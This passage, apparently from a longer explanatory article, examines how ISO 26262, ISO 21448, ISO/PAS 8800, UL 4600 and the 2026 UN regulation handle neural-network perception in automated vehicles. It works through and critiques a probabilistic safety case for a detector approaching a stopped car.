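The amount of work required depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the highest risk. Engineers set it according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, which recommends them more or less strongly depending on the level. Formal verification is one of eight methods for checking a unit's design and code, alongside walk-throughs, inspections and static analysis. The standard sets no permitted error rate for software. It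 is based on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

### Requirements that a network cannot meet

Salay and Czarnecki examined the software part of the standard's first edition, from 2011. A second edition appeared in December 2018, a few months after their report. Several of the requirements do not fit a learned component as written:

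- The specification of a unit must describe its behaviour in enough detail for someone to implement it.
- The source code must follow design principles such as one exit per function, limited use of pointers and no recursion.
- Testers must measure how much of the code's structure their tests cover, for example the share of statements executed.

A pedestrian detector cannot meet the requirement for a detailed specification. The other two requirements, for design principles and code coverage, are easy to meet but no longer serve their purpose. The code that runs a network can follow every design principle, since it mostly multiplies and adds, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the principles do not cover. Processing a single image usually executes nearly every statement in that code, so high coverage is almost no evidence that the network works.

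Unit tests must also demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failure on the test set is serious, because a programmer can normally correct an error for a known input. Neural networks, however, typically fail on some test images even after training.

A specification would not remove all these difficulties. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that if there were a specification but people could not interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods would still apply but only 26% of the verification methods, with methods weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them.

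They propose keeping the structure of ISO 26262 and changing what counts as a requirement. Where learning is unavoidable, the strongest partial specification and a set of data requirements would replace the complete specification. Developers would also have to

- show that the data meet their requirements, and that these and the partial specification together cover the possible inputs adequately
- quantify the uncertainty in the data, such as sensor noise and differences between training and test data
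- check that the network passed or failed each test for the intended reason

The last rule would catch a detector that finds pedestrians by recognising the zebra crossing under their feet. Such a detector can pass many tests and still miss people who cross elsewhere.

It is difficult to audit whether a specification is the strongest possible, because developers can nearly always add another condition, and an assessor can show that a specification is too weak only by finding a stronger one that also holds. Deciding what counts as safety-critical needs similar care. ISO 26262 requires software safety requirements only for functions whose failure could cause harm, so Salay and Czarnecki would exempt a detector's object labels if only its bounding boxes affect safety. In the Tempe crash, however, the changing labels disrupted the software's prediction of the woman's path, so the labels were safety-critical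 too.

### Hazards without a malfunction

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware and software failures, from nominal safety, which concerns a vehicle's decisions when nothing has failed. ISO 26262 covers only functional safety, so it does not cover a camera dazzled by low sun if no part is broken and the detector is running the program its developers installed.

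ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction. These can come from performance limits, foreseeable misuse or an insufficient specification, for example one that omits wheelchair users. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun. They test known hazardous scenarios and improve the system or restrict its operational design domain until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also use test drives and simulation to estimate how often unknown hazardous scenarios still occur.

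ISO 21448 therefore accepts test results for known scenarios, and evidence that the risk from unknown ones is low, in place of a proved postcondition. The limits on test mileage described earlier apply to that evidence when the events are rare. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the 2018 draft mainly addressed the vehicle level and gave no specific requirements for developing the vehicle's software.

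ISO/PAS 8800 partly makes up for the lack of a complete specification. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the collection and checking of data sets, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after release. The developer combines the results in an assurance argument, which takes the place of a proof. The document does not set an error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is meant for urgent needs. ISO reviews such documents after three years, and within six it must withdraw them or turn them into full standards.

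UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, centres on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set pass marks for the vehicle's performance. It also calls for manufacturers to monitor whether the claims in the safety case remain true. If a case claims that the detector misses the car ahead in fewer than 7% of frames, the manufacturer might compare the detector's output with lidar or radar data from cars in service. A higher rate would mean the argument no longer holds, even if no car had crashed.

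### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved a UN Regulation and a parallel global technical regulation for systems that perform the entire driving task. The UN Regulation belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Countries must implement the global technical regulation through their own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

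The UN Regulation on driverless vehicles cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) informed the participating countries that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

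The UNECE rules for fully autonomous vehicles require an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they do not apply to end-to-end networks that rely on a human driver to take over.

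The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement applies to the whole vehicle and is not a formal specification. Some aviation rules similarly refer to what a pilot of a certain skill can do, which Sogokon and colleagues say nobody can yet formalise. Manufacturers and authorities therefore have to agree on what evidence is enough. A guidance document on this was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due that September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

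### A safety case for one stopped car

A safety case for perception has to connect error rates on images with the risk of a crash. According to *The missing link*, an earlier template lacks this connection. The paper quotes two of the template's sample claims, one that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

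*The missing link* makes the connection with probability theory. It adopts a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that the intermediate steps of a safety case should be deductive, so that generalisations from data enter only at the lowest level. The top claim limits the probability that a perception error causes a crash in any given frame, which lasts 0.1 seconds. The argument then divides these crashes by hazard:

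total ≤ sum of the limits for all listed hazards + a limit for everything else

The paper works through one hazard, a stopped car ahead. The automated car travels at up to 40 km/h, and a trained detector called PointPillars looks for vehicles in its lidar data. The limit for this hazard is a product of three probabilities:

P(approach to a stopped car) × P(dangerous pattern of misses, given an approach) × P(crash, given both)

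A single missed frame is harmless, because a tracking program keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames at ten frames per second, leads to a collision. They therefore defined the dangerous pattern as at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames during one approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

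They then tested the detector on KITTI recordings that show a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence, the limits are 6.7% and 11.0%. If p is the miss rate and misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives 0.00115% for ordinary scenes and 0.206% for crowded ones. Weighted by how common the two types of scene are, the result is about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. The researchers assumed one approach every 500 m, so their limit for this hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or about one crash every 5,000 km at 40 km/h.

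| Step in the argument | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Add the limits for listed hazards and the remainder | – | deduction |
| Limit the remainder | left open | data and judgement about the hazard list |
| Multiply the three probabilities | – | deduction |
| One approach every 500 m | 0.0022 per frame | assumption |
| Fewer than 14 misses cause no crash | about 0 | physical model, simulation and judgement |
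| 14 or more misses always cause a crash | 1 | cautious assumption |
| Share of crowded scenes | at most 4.3% | data |
| Miss rate per frame | at most 6.7% and 11.0% | data |
| Misses are independent | – | judgement |
| At least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% and 0.206% | deduction from the two rows above |

One crash every 5,000 km from a single hazard would be unacceptable on a public road, but this rate is an upper limit based on a small data set, and the paper presents it as a demonstration. The calculation can already guide further work. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but contribute 89% of the limit, so developers should first collect more frames of crowded scenes. When they retrain the detector, they only have to measure new miss rates, because the rest of the argument stays the same.

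### Weak steps in the calculation

The deductive steps are correct, but several of the inputs are weaker than they look. The 4.5% for crowded scenes represents three misses in 67 frames. Its upper limit of 11.0% comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives 15.4%. Because the argument needs 14 misses, this change makes the limit for the hazard about 16 times as high, or one crash every 320 km.

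The assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame matters even more. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has such an unusual shape or surface that the detector misses it in every frame. These cars alone would cause a dangerous pattern of misses on one approach in 1,000, ten times the published limit for all cars together. *The missing link* acknowledges that misses are unlikely to be independent for unusual cars and suggests a separate formula for them.

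The threshold of 14 frames also applies only if the tracking program has already detected the stopped car. The modelled approach begins 34.7 m away, and at 40 km/h the automated car needs 21.6 m to stop under its hardest braking. If the stopped car comes into view only at the start of the approach, perhaps from behind a turning lorry, the automated car has just under 1.2 seconds before it must brake, so twelve missed frames are enough to cause a crash.

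Nobody can calculate the remainder, because it consists of hazards that are not on the list. The paper suggests starting from an American catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Those crashes mostly involved human drivers, though, and an automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do, for example by braking hard for a reflection.

### Sound adaptation or insufficient evidence

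The case for these standards starts from the lack of a complete specification. Regulators could prohibit learned perception, but the standards instead require manufacturers to document and test their assumptions. Conventional car software seldom comes with a full proof either, and regulators license human drivers without specifying how they recognise a pedestrian. An examiner watches a sample of driving and, as Sogokon and colleagues observe, judges it by a personal interpretation of the rules. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the new rules for setting uniform requirements without favouring a particular technology.

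Passing a driving test is weaker evidence for a network than for a person. An examiner can reasonably expect that someone who notices pedestrians on the test will also notice a wheelchair user the next day, because people perceive things in much the same way. Nobody has comparable grounds for expecting this of a network, so showing that it is competent takes far more evidence than it does for a human learner.

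Critics can also point out that a manufacturer writes its own safety case and chooses the hazards, data and assumptions. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of researchers and practitioners, that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The international motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

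The stopped-car example supports both assessments. Because the argument is written out, an outsider can find the three misses in 67 frames and recalculate the limit. But the argument was complete in form before anyone checked it, with a claim at every level and evidence at the bottom. The assurance a safety case provides therefore depends heavily on assessors who have the data, the time to repeat the calculations and the authority to refuse approval.
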